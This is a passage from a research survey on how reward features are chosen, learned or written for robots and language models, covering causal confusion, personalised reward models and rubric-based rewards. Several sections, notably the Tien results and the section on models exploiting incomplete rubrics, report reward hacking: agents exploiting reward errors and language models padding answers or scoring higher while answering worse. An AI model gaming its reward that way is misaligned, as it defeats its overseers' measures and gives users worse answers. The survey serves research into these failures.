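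The simulated tests were easier than real use in two ways. The program decided when to stop by comparing trajectories using the true features, which a real robot wouldn't have, so a person would need to judge whether the behaviour was right. In the robot arm test, the scene description listed only the laptop and the person, so GPT-4o had few wrong answers to choose from. Peng and colleagues add that the method works only if the language model's assumptions match what the person wants. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o and would probably name ordinary features more reliably, but that wouldn't help with an unusual preference that the demonstrations barely reveal.

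Letting people say what is wrong can reduce the guessing. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) revises the feature set using spoken or written corrections and sets the weights using demonstrations. The reasoning is that words are good at identifying which features matter, while demonstrations are better at conveying how much they matter. "Keep away from the laptop" tells the robot that distance from the laptop matters, but not whether keeping that distance is worth a five-second detour.

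### Features that nobody brings up

The variance test needs the missing feature to be in the candidate set already, feature traces need a person who can demonstrate it, and ALGAE needs a language model to propose it and data to calculate it from.

Suppose the robot's motors are loud enough to wake a baby in the next room, but the candidate set contains only distances and angles. The person guides the arm with the motors off, so every demonstration is silent. The demonstrated path looks normal, so the robot's confidence stays high. A language model that compares this path with the robot's own receives only positions and rotations, and may find no difference worth explaining. The person doesn't mention noise because they have never heard the robot carry a cup by itself.

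If a robot's reward has no feature for noise, the problem first shows when the noise wakes a baby and someone stops the robot. A confidence test might then detect that no known feature explains the interruption. Adding a noise feature would still require a microphone, or a recorded quantity such as motor speed that could stand in for the noise.

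## Features learned by neural reward models

A neural network can use a feature that nobody has named. Given a robot's sensor readings or the text of an answer, it can learn from people's choices which aspects of that input matter. In principle, it could learn to penalise a noisy motor even if nobody mentioned noise.

### Features without names

A reward network passes its input through several layers, each of which computes a new set of numbers from the previous set. The final layer usually takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's numbers. This works like the coffee robot's linear reward, except that training determines the features φ as well as the weights w. For example, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) used networks with 64 units in the last hidden layer. Each unit is in effect a reward feature that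 can depend on the whole input.

These features needn't match anything a person would choose, because many different sets of features produce exactly the same reward. The coffee robot's reward used travel time and time near the laptop, weighted −1 and −5. A network could instead use their sum, weighted −3, and travel time minus laptop time, weighted +2. Route A has 6 seconds of travel and 2 near the laptop, so its return is −3 × 8 + 2 × 4 = −16, the same as before. Preference data can't be used to tell which version is "right", and neither of the new features means much on its own.

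### The argument that learning removes omission

Designers omit features they haven't thought of. A network doesn't depend on anyone thinking of them, so learning the features might seem to solve the problem. The argument needs three premises:

1. The input contains whatever people care about, or enough information to calculate it.
2. It varies in the training data, and people's choices reflect that variation.
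3. The network bases the reward on the thing itself, rather than on something that merely tends to accompany it.

The robot with the noisy motor failed the first two because it recorded nothing related to noise and all its demonstrations were silent. Even with a microphone and some noisy trips, it would fail the third if the noisy trips were also the ones where the arm passed close to a person, and the network learned to penalise closeness instead of noise.

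### Fifteen drivers and one learned feature

Katz, Maleki and colleagues tried an early version of this idea in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*. They began with four hand-coded features for a simulated car: its lane position, speed, heading and closeness to another car. They then added a fifth, computed by a small neural network, and trained the network and all five feature weights on the same preferences.

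Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 preference queries for training and validation, then 75 more for testing. The learned feature improved predictions by 2% to 21% for 14 of them, all except the driver whose choices the hand-coded features already predicted best. The learned feature also made the rewards more personal. With the hand-coded features alone, the best route was almost identical for all but one driver, while adding the learned feature led to more varied routes.

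The experiment also shows how the first premise can fail. The network received the distance between the two cars, but not which one was in front. For one driver, the learned feature therefore had the same value whether the other car was ahead or behind. Katz and colleagues had to notice the missing information and add an input that combined the gap along the road with the difference in speed. The retrained network then showed that this driver preferred to be in front, without anyone having to define a feature for it.

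### Accurate predictions, bad behaviour

Tien and colleagues tested the argument under more favourable conditions in three simulated tasks: moving an arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. The reward model's input contained everything needed to calculate the ground-truth reward. A program used that reward to label 52,326 pairs of trajectories, so the labels contained no human mistakes. The trajectories came from a competent agent with different amounts of random noise added to its actions.

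| Task | Test preferences predicted correctly | Success of agents trained on the learned reward | Success of agents trained on the ground truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards predicted preferences well, but agents trained on them performed badly. Each learned reward gave its own bad agent a higher score than the good agent trained on the ground-truth reward, so the training algorithm did not cause the failure.

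The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the person's mouth and sometimes past it, behind the head. In most of the training data, the spoon approached from the front. Suppose it was always between 0 and 60 centimetres in front of the mouth. Two rewards would then fit the data perfectly: minus the distance to the mouth, and minus the position, which is negative behind the mouth. They differ only behind the mouth, where there is no data. At 20 centimetres behind it, the first reward is −20 and the second is +20, which is higher than the 0 for reaching the mouth.

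The reaching arm folded up and spun. High speed went with slightly higher reward in the training data, so the network learned to reward speed a little. The agent spun much faster than any arm in the data, which turned this small error into a large learned reward.

Causal confusion occurs when a reward model relies on something that accompanies the cause of people's preferences instead of the cause itself. In goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right during training. An agent may learn to run right instead of looking for the coin, and better reward features would not prevent this.

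Removing inputs that the true reward didn't use, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved the reaching agents. The more of these inputs remained, the worse the agents did. Giving the network more inputs therefore makes it less likely to lack one it needs, but each extra input may also correlate with the reward without being part of it. Removing inputs didn't help with feeding, because the misleading input was the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which the reward needs.

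Leaving out a necessary input can make a learned reward fail. In a version of the robot feeding task where the learned reward worked well, agents succeeded 97.3% of the time. When Tien and colleagues hid the food particles from the reward network, success fell to 4.0% because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. Agents trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing the food, so a reward network may need information that the agent doesn't need.

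In the scratching task, the network must also be able to build the feature from its inputs. A successful scratch means touching the target, moving far enough from the previous point of contact and not pressing too hard. The network had all the necessary measurements but never learned to combine them, even when the researchers enlarged it, gave it more data and removed irrelevant inputs. Performance improved sharply when they supplied a ready-made "scratched" feature.

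These problems were hard to detect from accuracy on test preferences. In experiments with noisy answers, some networks with 99.5% accuracy produced worse agents than networks with 98.5% accuracy trained on less data. As with the Mirage reward, the errors were in behaviour that was rare in the data. Tien and colleagues tried one way of penalising agents for straying from the training data, but it made performance worse because the agents exploited errors in the penalty too.

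### Teaching the network what the cause is

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who wants a robot to fetch a box big enough for toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always chooses the large red box. A network can predict these choices perfectly from colour alone, and then choose a small red box over a large blue one. The choices don't show whether size or colour mattered, but people can often say why they prefer something, and here the person could add "because it picks up the large box".

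Hwang and colleagues use a language model to turn each reason into a direction in the space of learned features. They split the reward for a trajectory into two parts:

R = R(along the reason) + R(everything else)

Training pushes the first part to explain the person's choice. The stricter of two versions also pushes the second part to be equal for the two trajectories, so that colour cannot explain the choice. In tests with the colours swapped, the method's predictions of preferences were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those of the methods it was compared with. On new tasks, agents trained on its rewards did up to twice as well.

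A stated reason still leaves some ambiguity, because the network has to learn what "large" looks like. If every large box is red, the training rule alone doesn't stop the network from treating redness as a sign of size. The method also can't help with anything people don't mention.

Reward models for language models have similar problems. People may prefer an answer because it is accurate, but if accurate answers in the data also tend to be longer, the model may learn to reward length. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, address this by adding two kinds of artificial comparisons:

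- A language model lists the qualities that should matter for a question, such as accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them. The better version is labelled as preferred.
- Two existing answers appear with an unrelated question and are labelled as a tie. If both are about photosynthesis and the question is about tax, neither deserves a higher reward for being longer.

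The second kind makes the network less likely to reward superficial features, and no one has to list those features. The method raised average accuracy by up to 5.4% on RewardBench, a standard set of test comparisons for reward models. Accuracy rose by up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning.

However, the method relies on a list of the qualities that matter, and this list can again omit some. Suppose people care about politeness, but the language model doesn't list it. No rewritten answer then trains the network to reward politeness, and a polite and a rude answer to an unrelated question count as a tie. The original preferences still contain some evidence that politeness matters, but the artificial ones counteract it.

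### Shared features, individual weights

Combining everyone's preferences can also hide a feature. If half of people like long answers and the other half dislike them equally strongly, length has no effect on the average preference. Learning a length feature would then do little to improve a network's predictions on the combined data, even though everyone cares about length.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, avoid this by recording who gave each answer. Their reward for person h is

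R_h(x, y) = w_h·φ(x, y)

where x is the prompt and y is the answer. Everyone shares the features φ, but each person has their own weights w_h. Suppose two answers have feature values of (2, 1) and (1, 3). Someone with weights of (1, −0.5) gives them rewards of 1.5 and −0.5, and prefers the first. Someone with weights of (0.5, 1) gives them 2 and 3.5, and prefers the second.

The model learns the features and the raters' weights together during training. For a new person, it keeps the features fixed and learns only the weights, using logistic regression, a simple statistical method that can work with few answers.

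Barreto and colleagues tested this on simulated people who either liked or disliked each of 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs. The reward model had to discover useful features without access to that list. After ten answers from a new simulated person, it predicted that person's other preferences correctly about 70% of the time. When the researchers refitted the final weights of an ordinary reward model, it did no better than a model that made no adjustment for the individual. Its features, learned from average preferences, apparently lacked the information needed to represent disagreement between people.

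In the simulation, each person's preferences were a weighted sum of shared features, as the method assumes. A more realistic test used existing reward models in place of people, eight on one dataset and ten on another. Each model in turn served as the new person and supplied 50 answers. The method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases, but the reward models represent averages over groups, so this test doesn't show how well the method would work for individuals.

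The new person's weights can only apply to features the network has already learned. If none of the original raters cares whether an answer works with a screen reader, the network is unlikely to learn that feature, and if it doesn't, a new person who depends on it can't add it by answering questions. This makes it important to have many different raters. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error for the whole population. With a fixed number of raters, the bound never reaches zero, however many answers each one gives.

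### A test with 28 people

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) develops essentially the same model and tests it on real people. The method also selects which answers a new person is asked to compare, picking those whose difference in reward is most uncertain. In simulation, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

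In the study, 28 volunteers each compared 30 pairs of answers. The first 15 comparisons determined the person's weights. The other 15 paired GPT-4o's default answer with a version adapted to those weights. Participants didn't know about this division. They chose the personalised answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57.4% to 76.6%).

This is good evidence that people preferred the adapted answers, but weaker evidence that the answers suited them individually. If most people like slightly more detail than GPT-4o gives by default, adding detail for everyone would also win most comparisons. Showing participants some answers adapted to somebody else would have helped distinguish individual fit from a general preference for detail.

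The features came from 84 simulated users played by a language model. Each user had two traits, such as a liking for concise answers, from a list the researchers had chosen. When GPT-4 labelled the learned features, it described some of them in terms close to the original traits, such as "Informal vs. Formal". The features were useful to real people, but preferences outside the researchers' list had little chance of becoming features.

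Shenfeld and colleagues would have preferred to learn the features from real people, but few datasets have many people judging the same pairs of answers. They used language models to supply extra preferences for another dataset too. On that dataset, personalised answers beat the defaults 76.7% of the time after five responses from a user, compared with 61.9% for answers based on instructions the users wrote themselves. Comparisons may therefore capture preferences that people don't put into words, though language models also made the final judgements.

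### Making learned features readable

A reward model's hidden units are hard to interpret, so it is difficult to check what the model rewards. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts the units' values into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. It learns to reconstruct the original values from the active features. Because each feature is active only in certain contexts, researchers can often describe what those contexts have in common.

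In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built this translation into the reward model. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 language model, removed all the later layers and calculated the reward as a weighted sum of the autoencoder's features. They then trained those weights and the earlier layers on ordinary preference data. The larger version has 65,536 features, with at most 192 active for any answer.

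GPT-4o named the features from examples of text that activated them. A feature it associated with harmful advice had a negative weight, and one it associated with ethical considerations had a positive weight. These names are approximate. The examples for the "ethical considerations" feature include a warning about requests for sensitive information and a stock closing line that invites further questions, so the model may partly be rewarding a polite ending.

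The researchers also changed the weight of one safety-related feature, which raised rewards for good answers to safety questions and hardly changed other rewards. Because the reward is a weighted sum, changing one weight can only affect answers that activate that feature. The result is therefore evidence that the feature was active mainly where it should have been.

Making the features readable didn't reduce accuracy. The larger version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, compared with 71.8 for a strong conventional reward model nearly twice its size. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4. But the main experiments did not train a language model on the reward, so they did not test whether readable features prevent the kind of failure that Tien and colleagues found.

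A readable list makes it easier to spot a feature that shouldn't count. It helps less with finding omissions, because someone has to think of what is missing before they can look for it among 65,536 features.

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) use a sparse autoencoder to select a much shorter list of features. They score each feature by how much more often it is active in preferred answers than in rejected ones, so a feature active in 30% of preferred answers and 10% of rejected ones scores 0.2. They keep the 128 features most associated with preferred answers and the 128 most associated with rejected ones. Without changing the language model, they then train a small network to predict preferences from how strongly each answer matches these features.

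This resembles selecting features by their statistics in demonstrations and has the same weakness, since a feature can be common in preferred answers without being the reason people prefer them. The choice of features also had only a small effect on accuracy. On three datasets about safety and truthfulness, the selected features predicted between 90.2% and 94.4% of preferences correctly, compared with between 88.0% and 93.0% for random features.

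Liu and colleagues also compared their model with one that used all the hidden values directly, which was at most 0.3 percentage points more accurate. They then used each model to discard unreliable comparisons from a language model's training data. Language models trained on the remaining data scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher when the sparse-feature model was used for filtering. This fits the idea that a short list of features works better on unfamiliar text, but the differences are small. Filtering is also a much less demanding test than reinforcement learning, in which a model can learn to give answers that exploit the reward's errors.

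### Adding designer-chosen features back

A learned reward can also include features that a designer chose, as in the driving study. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) added four such features to reward models for language models: the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it is a refusal, and how similar its meaning is to the prompt's. Their reward is a weighted sum of the network's own features, these four, and interactions between the two groups.

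They tested ten models on Anthropic's public dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, and the added features improved all ten. For the best model, they also tested each feature separately. The AUC in the table below measures how well the scores separate preferred from rejected answers, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Features in the reward | AUC | Preferences predicted correctly |
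| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned from text only | 0.74 | 72% |
| Text and length | 0.77 | 75% |
| Text and toxicity | 0.80 | 78% |
| Text and refusal | 0.76 | 74% |
| Text and similarity | 0.79 | 77% |
| Text and all four | 0.84 | 83% |

Toxicity raised AUC the most of any single feature, and all four features together raised it more than any one alone. The separate gains add up to 0.16, but the combined gain is only 0.10, so the features seem to overlap.

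Some of these gains are hard to explain. Preferred and rejected answers had almost the same refusal rate, about 72% to 73%, so refusing did not make an answer more likely to be preferred overall. Preferred answers were also only about 16 characters longer on average, out of roughly 950. Refusals could still matter in combination with the text, for example if people like refusals of dangerous requests and dislike refusals of harmless ones. Oprea and Bâra likewise attribute the improvement to combinations of features. The network could have learned those combinations from the text, so the results suggest it can miss useful features even when its input contains them.

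A feature can improve a reward model's predictions without being worth rewarding. Srivastava and colleagues treat answer length as a misleading correlate and try to make the reward ignore it, while Oprea and Bâra include it because it helps predict people's choices. If length gets a positive weight, a language model trained on the reward could get a higher reward by padding its answers. Oprea and Bâra did not train a language model on their reward, so their results don't show whether this would happen.

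## Discovered and human-written criteria for rewarding language models

A developer can write out the reward features as a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, instead of leaving a reward model to form features that nobody has named. A language model acting as judge marks each criterion as met or unmet. Each verdict is a reward feature with a value of 1 or 0, and the points for that criterion are its weight. Unlike the coffee robot's reward, which has the same features on every trip, a rubric can have different features for every question.

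### How a rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculate the reward as a weighted average:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here c is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the number of points. If the only criterion is that the final answer matches the correct one, the reward is the usual one for training models on maths problems. Longer rubrics extend the method to questions that have no single right answer.

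One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood over the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. Suppose answer A works through the formula and recommends the full 780, while answer B applies the formula without showing the steps and recommends 150. A version of the rubric cut down to three criteria scores them as follows:

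| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applies the right formula | 5 | Met | Met |
| Recommends about 150 at first | 5 | Unmet | Met |
| Shows the calculation | 3 | Met | Unmet |
| Reward | | 8/13 = 0.62 | 10/13 = 0.77 |

If the rubric leaves out the dose, A scores 8/8 = 1 and B scores 5/8 = 0.63, so training would favour an answer that recommends five times the safe dose. As with the forgotten laptop, changing the points for the remaining criteria can't fix this, because A meets both and B meets only one.

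Gunjal and colleagues had language models write a rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, usually with a reference answer as a guide. They then trained a small language model with rewards based on these rubrics. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, worked less well because it missed what each question required.

They also compared generated rubrics with rubrics written by doctors, using HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. Models trained on the doctors' rubrics scored 34.8% and models trained on generated ones scored 35.9%, a difference too small to show which rubrics were better. Without reference answers, the generated rubrics led to a score of only 32.0%. That was hardly better than the 31.7% from training without a rubric, where the judge compared each answer with the reference and gave it a mark out of ten. The generated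 rubrics were therefore competitive with the doctors' largely because of the reference answers.

### Extracting criteria from preferences

Even without reference answers, researchers can extract criteria from any available records of which answers people preferred. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) do this in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, with a method also known as Auto-Rubric. For each pair of answers, a language model proposes criteria that might explain the preference. A judge then compares the two answers using those criteria. If the judge picks the wrong one, the model revises the criteria and tries again, up to ten times.

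This produces many near-duplicates, such as "is concise" and "avoids needless words". To remove them, the method turns each criterion into a vector, so that criteria with similar meanings point in similar directions, and looks for the set with the highest coding rate:

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²n))

E contains the vectors of the n chosen criteria, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a tolerance, set to 0.5. If every vector has length 1, a single criterion has a coding rate of 0.80. Adding a duplicate leaves the rate at 0.80, while adding a completely unrelated criterion raises it to 1.10. The program keeps adding the criterion that raises the rate most, and stops when more criteria would raise it almost no further. In the main experiment, it stopped after 70 pairs with about 60 criteria, which the method grouped under five headings.

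The coding rate measures how different the criteria are, not how much they matter, so it could favour an unusual but trivial one. Still, choosing criteria at random instead lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.2 percentage points.

With the finished rubric, Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% on RewardBench 2, up from 74.4% without it. A conventional reward model of the same size from the Skywork series, trained on 26 million pairs, scored 78.2%, and another Skywork model scored 86.5%. The rubric came from only 70 pairs, but Qwen3-8B could already judge answers fairly well, and those pairs mainly helped to spell out what it should look for.

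Xie and colleagues also tested two sets of judging instructions written by experts. Qwen3-8B averaged 84.6% over four benchmarks with the extracted rubric and about 82% with either set of expert instructions. On one benchmark, JudgeBench, both sets of instructions did better than the extracted rubric. The instructions were general, so this was an easier test for the extracted rubric than a comparison with criteria people wrote for each question.

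The rubric also seemed less likely to reward answers for being long. Xie and colleagues used it to choose the preferred answers for training another language model. Adjusting for style raised that model's win rate on a chat benchmark from 54.2% to 57.0%, but lowered the win rate of a model trained on Skywork's choices from 55.1% to 50.3%.

### Criteria that separate good answers from near misses

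Criteria like "clear" and "complete" often can't separate two decent answers. Suppose someone asks for a polite email saying that they have no partners yet and will follow up later. One draft says just that, and another adds paragraphs about language practice sessions. Both are clear and complete, so the rubric needs a criterion like "sticks to the requested content".

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, look for criteria of this kind. They ask a language model what distinguishes the preferred answer from the rejected one, and collect the results in a shared bank of about 1,000 criteria. The score for a pair of answers is

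F = α₁w₁z₁ + α₂w₂z₂ + …

where z is positive if a criterion favours the first answer and negative if it favours the second. The weight w is the same for every question, while α depends on the question and is zero for criteria that don't apply to it. Both are learned from about 36,000 human preferences.

The method then looks for pairs that the current criteria rank incorrectly or barely separate. For each pair, a language model writes a new answer that is plausible but worse than the preferred one, and proposes criteria that would distinguish the two. The bank stays fixed after three rounds, and the judge uses the six most relevant criteria for each new question. The method's name comes from support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary depends only on the cases closest to it.

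The table below shows the percentage of pairs judged correctly. RubricBench consists of pairs chosen because their superficial features tend to mislead judges, and it includes human-written criteria for each question. The other column shows the average over three general benchmarks. The same language model was the judge in every row except the last.

| Method | RubricBench | General benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
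| Human-written criteria | 83.1 | not tested |
| Support Vector Rubrics | 82.8 | 87.2 |
| Criteria written by the judge for each question | 59.0 | 78.5 |
| Judge without criteria | 55.2 | 87.0 |
| Skywork reward model | 61.0 | 90.3 |

On RubricBench, the learned criteria did almost exactly as well as the human ones. On the general benchmarks, the learned criteria barely helped the judge, and criteria it wrote for itself made its judgments considerably worse. Sun and colleagues suggest that these criteria replaced the judge's good overall impression with a cruder assessment. The Skywork model had the highest average on the general benchmarks, although the learned criteria were much better at checking whether answers followed precise instructions (81.9% against 64.1%).

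The learned criteria were weak on safety. On the safety questions in two of the general benchmarks, they scored 82.8% and 72.4%, compared with 91.4% and 83.3% for the same judge with no criteria. On RubricBench's safety questions, they scored 83.8%, compared with 92.5% for the human-written criteria. The preferences used for learning covered general, coding, scientific and multilingual questions, so they may have included few examples of when to refuse or add a warning. In *GenRubric*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) make the general point that criteria learned from preferences can only be as broad as the answers people compared.

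The learned and human criteria scored similarly on RubricBench, but they aren't interchangeable. They led to different verdicts on 26.8% of the pairs, and each set was right in about half of those cases. In one case, a person asked for a polished version of a self-introduction. Unlike the human rubric, the learned criteria didn't check whether the answer had done the task, so they favoured a neat list of suggestions over the rewritten text.

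Sun and colleagues did not train a language model on these rewards. The criteria separate existing answers well, but nobody has tested them on answers from a model trained to satisfy them.

### Mined and human-written criteria for writing

A third approach derives criteria from the writing request and needs no preferences. In *Writer-R1*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose 15 to 20 qualities that matter for a given request. The model merges these into five to eight criteria and describes what writing at each score would look like.

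Zhao and colleagues compared these mined rubrics with human-curated ones by using them as feedback. A language model wrote a draft, received an assessment based on the rubric and revised the draft up to four times. A separate model then graded the final text on WritingBench, a benchmark of 1,000 writing requests. The columns below are the models that did the writing.

| Source of the rubrics | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp |
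| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.803 | 0.824 | 0.838 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.809 | 0.855 | 0.849 |
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.809 | 0.845 | 0.843 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.788 | 0.846 | 0.836 |

Rubrics from Kimi-K2 and LongCat-Flash-Chat scored higher than the human ones for all three writers, while those from DeepSeek-R1 scored lower for two. Some gaps are only a few thousandths, and human-curated rubrics scored higher when LongCat-Flash-Chat was the writer. WritingBench also grades texts by criteria that a language model generated, which may favour feedback based on similar criteria.

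This experiment did not train the writers, so it doesn't show which rubrics make better rewards. Zhao and colleagues ran a training experiment, but it compared two kinds of generated rubric. A small model trained with the mined rubrics scored 0.863, compared with 0.766 for one trained with rubrics written in a single step. The models saw the rubric before writing, so part of that gap may come from better instructions rather than better rewards.

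Chen and colleagues measured agreement with experts more directly. They took 700 questions with expert-written rubrics, mostly about health, law and finance, and ranked eight answers to each question using both the expert rubrics and generated ones. Rankings based on GPT-5.2's rubrics had an average rank correlation of 0.43 with those based on the expert rubrics. The generator they trained themselves reached 0.46, while five earlier specialised generators scored between 0.18 and 0.27.

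Their training method also uses no human preferences. The generator writes eight rubrics for a question, and a language model writes an answer to suit each one. Each answer is then scored against all eight rubrics. A rubric receives a higher reward if the answer written for it also scores well on the others. This exposes a criterion missing from one rubric only if other rubrics include it.

### How much each criterion should count

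Even a complete rubric needs sensible weights, but the evidence on how much they matter is mixed. When Sun and colleagues gave their selected criteria equal weights, accuracy on RubricBench fell by 18.5 points. But when Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels marking criteria as essential or optional, the model they trained scored slightly higher (38.8% against 37.2%). One difference is that Sun and colleagues learned their weights from preferences, while a language model assigned the labels that Gunjal and colleagues removed.

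In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) identify two problems with giving each criterion a fixed number of points. Answers that meet quite different criteria can get the same total, and the points don't reflect how well a criterion separates the answers the model is currently writing. In their experiments, 52% to 81% of criteria got the same verdict for every answer in a group.

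Their alternative, Rubric Response Theory, borrows from the statistics of exam questions. Each criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which sets how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. An answer of quality z meets the criterion with probability

P = Φ(a(z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The reward is the value of z that best explains all the verdicts together, given a prior expectation that most answers are close to average. A small network predicts a and b from the wording of the question and the criterion, and training keeps updating it.

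Take three criteria with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, each with a discrimination of 1, and a standard normal prior for quality. All of these answers have the same number of criteria met as one other answer in the table:

| Criteria met | Share of points | Estimated quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy and medium | 2/3 | 0.34 |
| Medium and hard | 2/3 | 0.25 |
| Hard only | 1/3 | −0.25 |
| Easy only | 1/3 | −0.34 |

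When an answer meets two criteria, failing the easy one is a worse sign than failing the hard one, but when it meets only one, passing the hard one is a better sign than passing the easy one. Assigning each criterion a fixed number of points cannot produce this ranking, because the easy criterion would have to be worth more than the hard one in the first case and less in the second.

Compared with training on point totals, the method raised the share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points for one small model, Qwen3.5-4B. For two other models, the changes were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each result comes from a single training run, so the evidence that the method improves answers is weak. The evidence that it reduces judging is stronger. It asked the judge about only the most informative half of the criteria, and the average score stayed within 0.1 points of the score from training on point totals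 with all criteria judged.

An important criterion may be a poor indicator of an answer's general quality. Suppose that whether an answer recommends the safe dose of bicarbonate has little to do with how well it does on the other criteria. The model would give the dose criterion a low discrimination, so it would hardly affect the reward, even though it is the one that protects the patient. Yazdani and colleagues restrict the method to rubrics whose criteria all reflect one underlying quality, and suggest using several qualities where there are trade-offs.

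### Models exploit incomplete rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model can earn a reward it doesn't deserve. The judge may mark a criterion as met when it isn't, or may be right about every criterion while the rubric leaves something out. A stronger judge reduces the first problem but can't solve the second.

To test for omissions, the study had strong judges compare a model's answers from before and after training. Judges following the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but similar judges assessing the answers as a whole, without the rubric, preferred the original model's. Training had improved the qualities the rubric listed but worsened others, such as factual precision, relevance and conciseness. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a common form of this problem,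 in which models pad their answers with filler to satisfy criteria about completeness.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found an even larger decline in a medical setting. Training raised a small model's coverage score from 26.6 to 32.1, while its appropriateness score, based on doctors' criteria not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

Besides missing criteria, the way the verdicts were combined contributed to the collapse. In medicine and dialogue, changing it altered the size of the collapse even though the criteria stayed the same. When points are added up, a model can make up for a serious error by meeting several minor criteria. An answer that fails to tell someone to seek emergency care shouldn't be able to recover the lost points by being thorough about diet. Weighted sums have the same limitation for the coffee robot, whose penalty for being near the laptop should depend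 on whether the cup is open.

A rising total score can also hide a decline in some aspects of quality. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, divided rubrics into aspects of quality and found that the scores for some aspects fell steadily as the total rose. Models favoured the aspects that had the most criteria. If eight criteria concern detail and one concerns tone, detail has eight times the influence of tone, even if nobody intended that.

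The remedies depend on the fault. *MetaRubric* (2026) deals with judges that give credit for empty assurances and generic safety advice when the required content is missing. This is a measurement error, like the coffee robot's faulty detector. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each training step so that the model can't adapt to a fixed list. This may make the rubric harder to exploit, but it can't add missing criteria.

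*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs rubrics before training starts, while *CARE* (2026) updates them as the model finds new ways to exploit them, by rewriting a flawed criterion or adding a new one. Xia and colleagues instead look for missing criteria in overall preferences between answers, which can reflect qualities that no criterion mentions. For example, if people keep preferring an answer that gives a safe dose while the rubric scores it lower, the mismatch suggests that the rubric lacks a criterion. If people don't notice the dose, their preferences will not reveal the gap.

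## Reward programs written by language models, compared with hand-written rewards

In a simulator, the reward is usually a short computer program that reads positions, speeds and contact forces and returns a number. A language model can write one in seconds, but a sensible-looking draft may train a useless agent. Researchers therefore put the model through the same trial and error that human designers use. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, divides the process into five stages:

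1. A language model reads what the task is and how the simulated environment works, usually in the form of code, and drafts several candidate rewards. The researchers withhold any reward that came with the environment.
2. Automatic checks reject candidates that don't run. Some methods also reject a reward that ranks known failures above known successes.
3. A separate agent trains on each remaining candidate.
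4. The benchmark score, a person or another model grades the trained agents.
5. The method keeps the best reward, or several good ones, and the language model revises it in the light of what happened in training.

In one recorded run, the language model wrote eight rewards for a simulated robot arm that had to press a button. All eight passed the checks, and a separate agent trained on each for a million steps. The agent trained on reward A pressed the button in 89% of trials, while the agent trained on reward H never did. The model wrote all eight from the same task description, so a designer who had asked for only one could have received either A or H.

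Eureka, the method used in this run, kept reward A, dropped the other seven, and gave the language model a record of how A's components, such as "reach" and "press", changed during training. This record can help explain a failure, which a success rate alone can't. If the reach component rises while the press component stays flat, the arm is probably getting to the button without pushing it. The model used the record to revise the reward for the next round.

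A revision of a reward program can change the features, their weights or the way a feature is measured. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. The first draft added the distance d between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so the hand earned more by keeping its fingers away. The revision replaced d with exp(−10d), which is 1 at contact and 0.37 at a distance of 0.1. It also added a penalty for fast spinning and weighted all the components.

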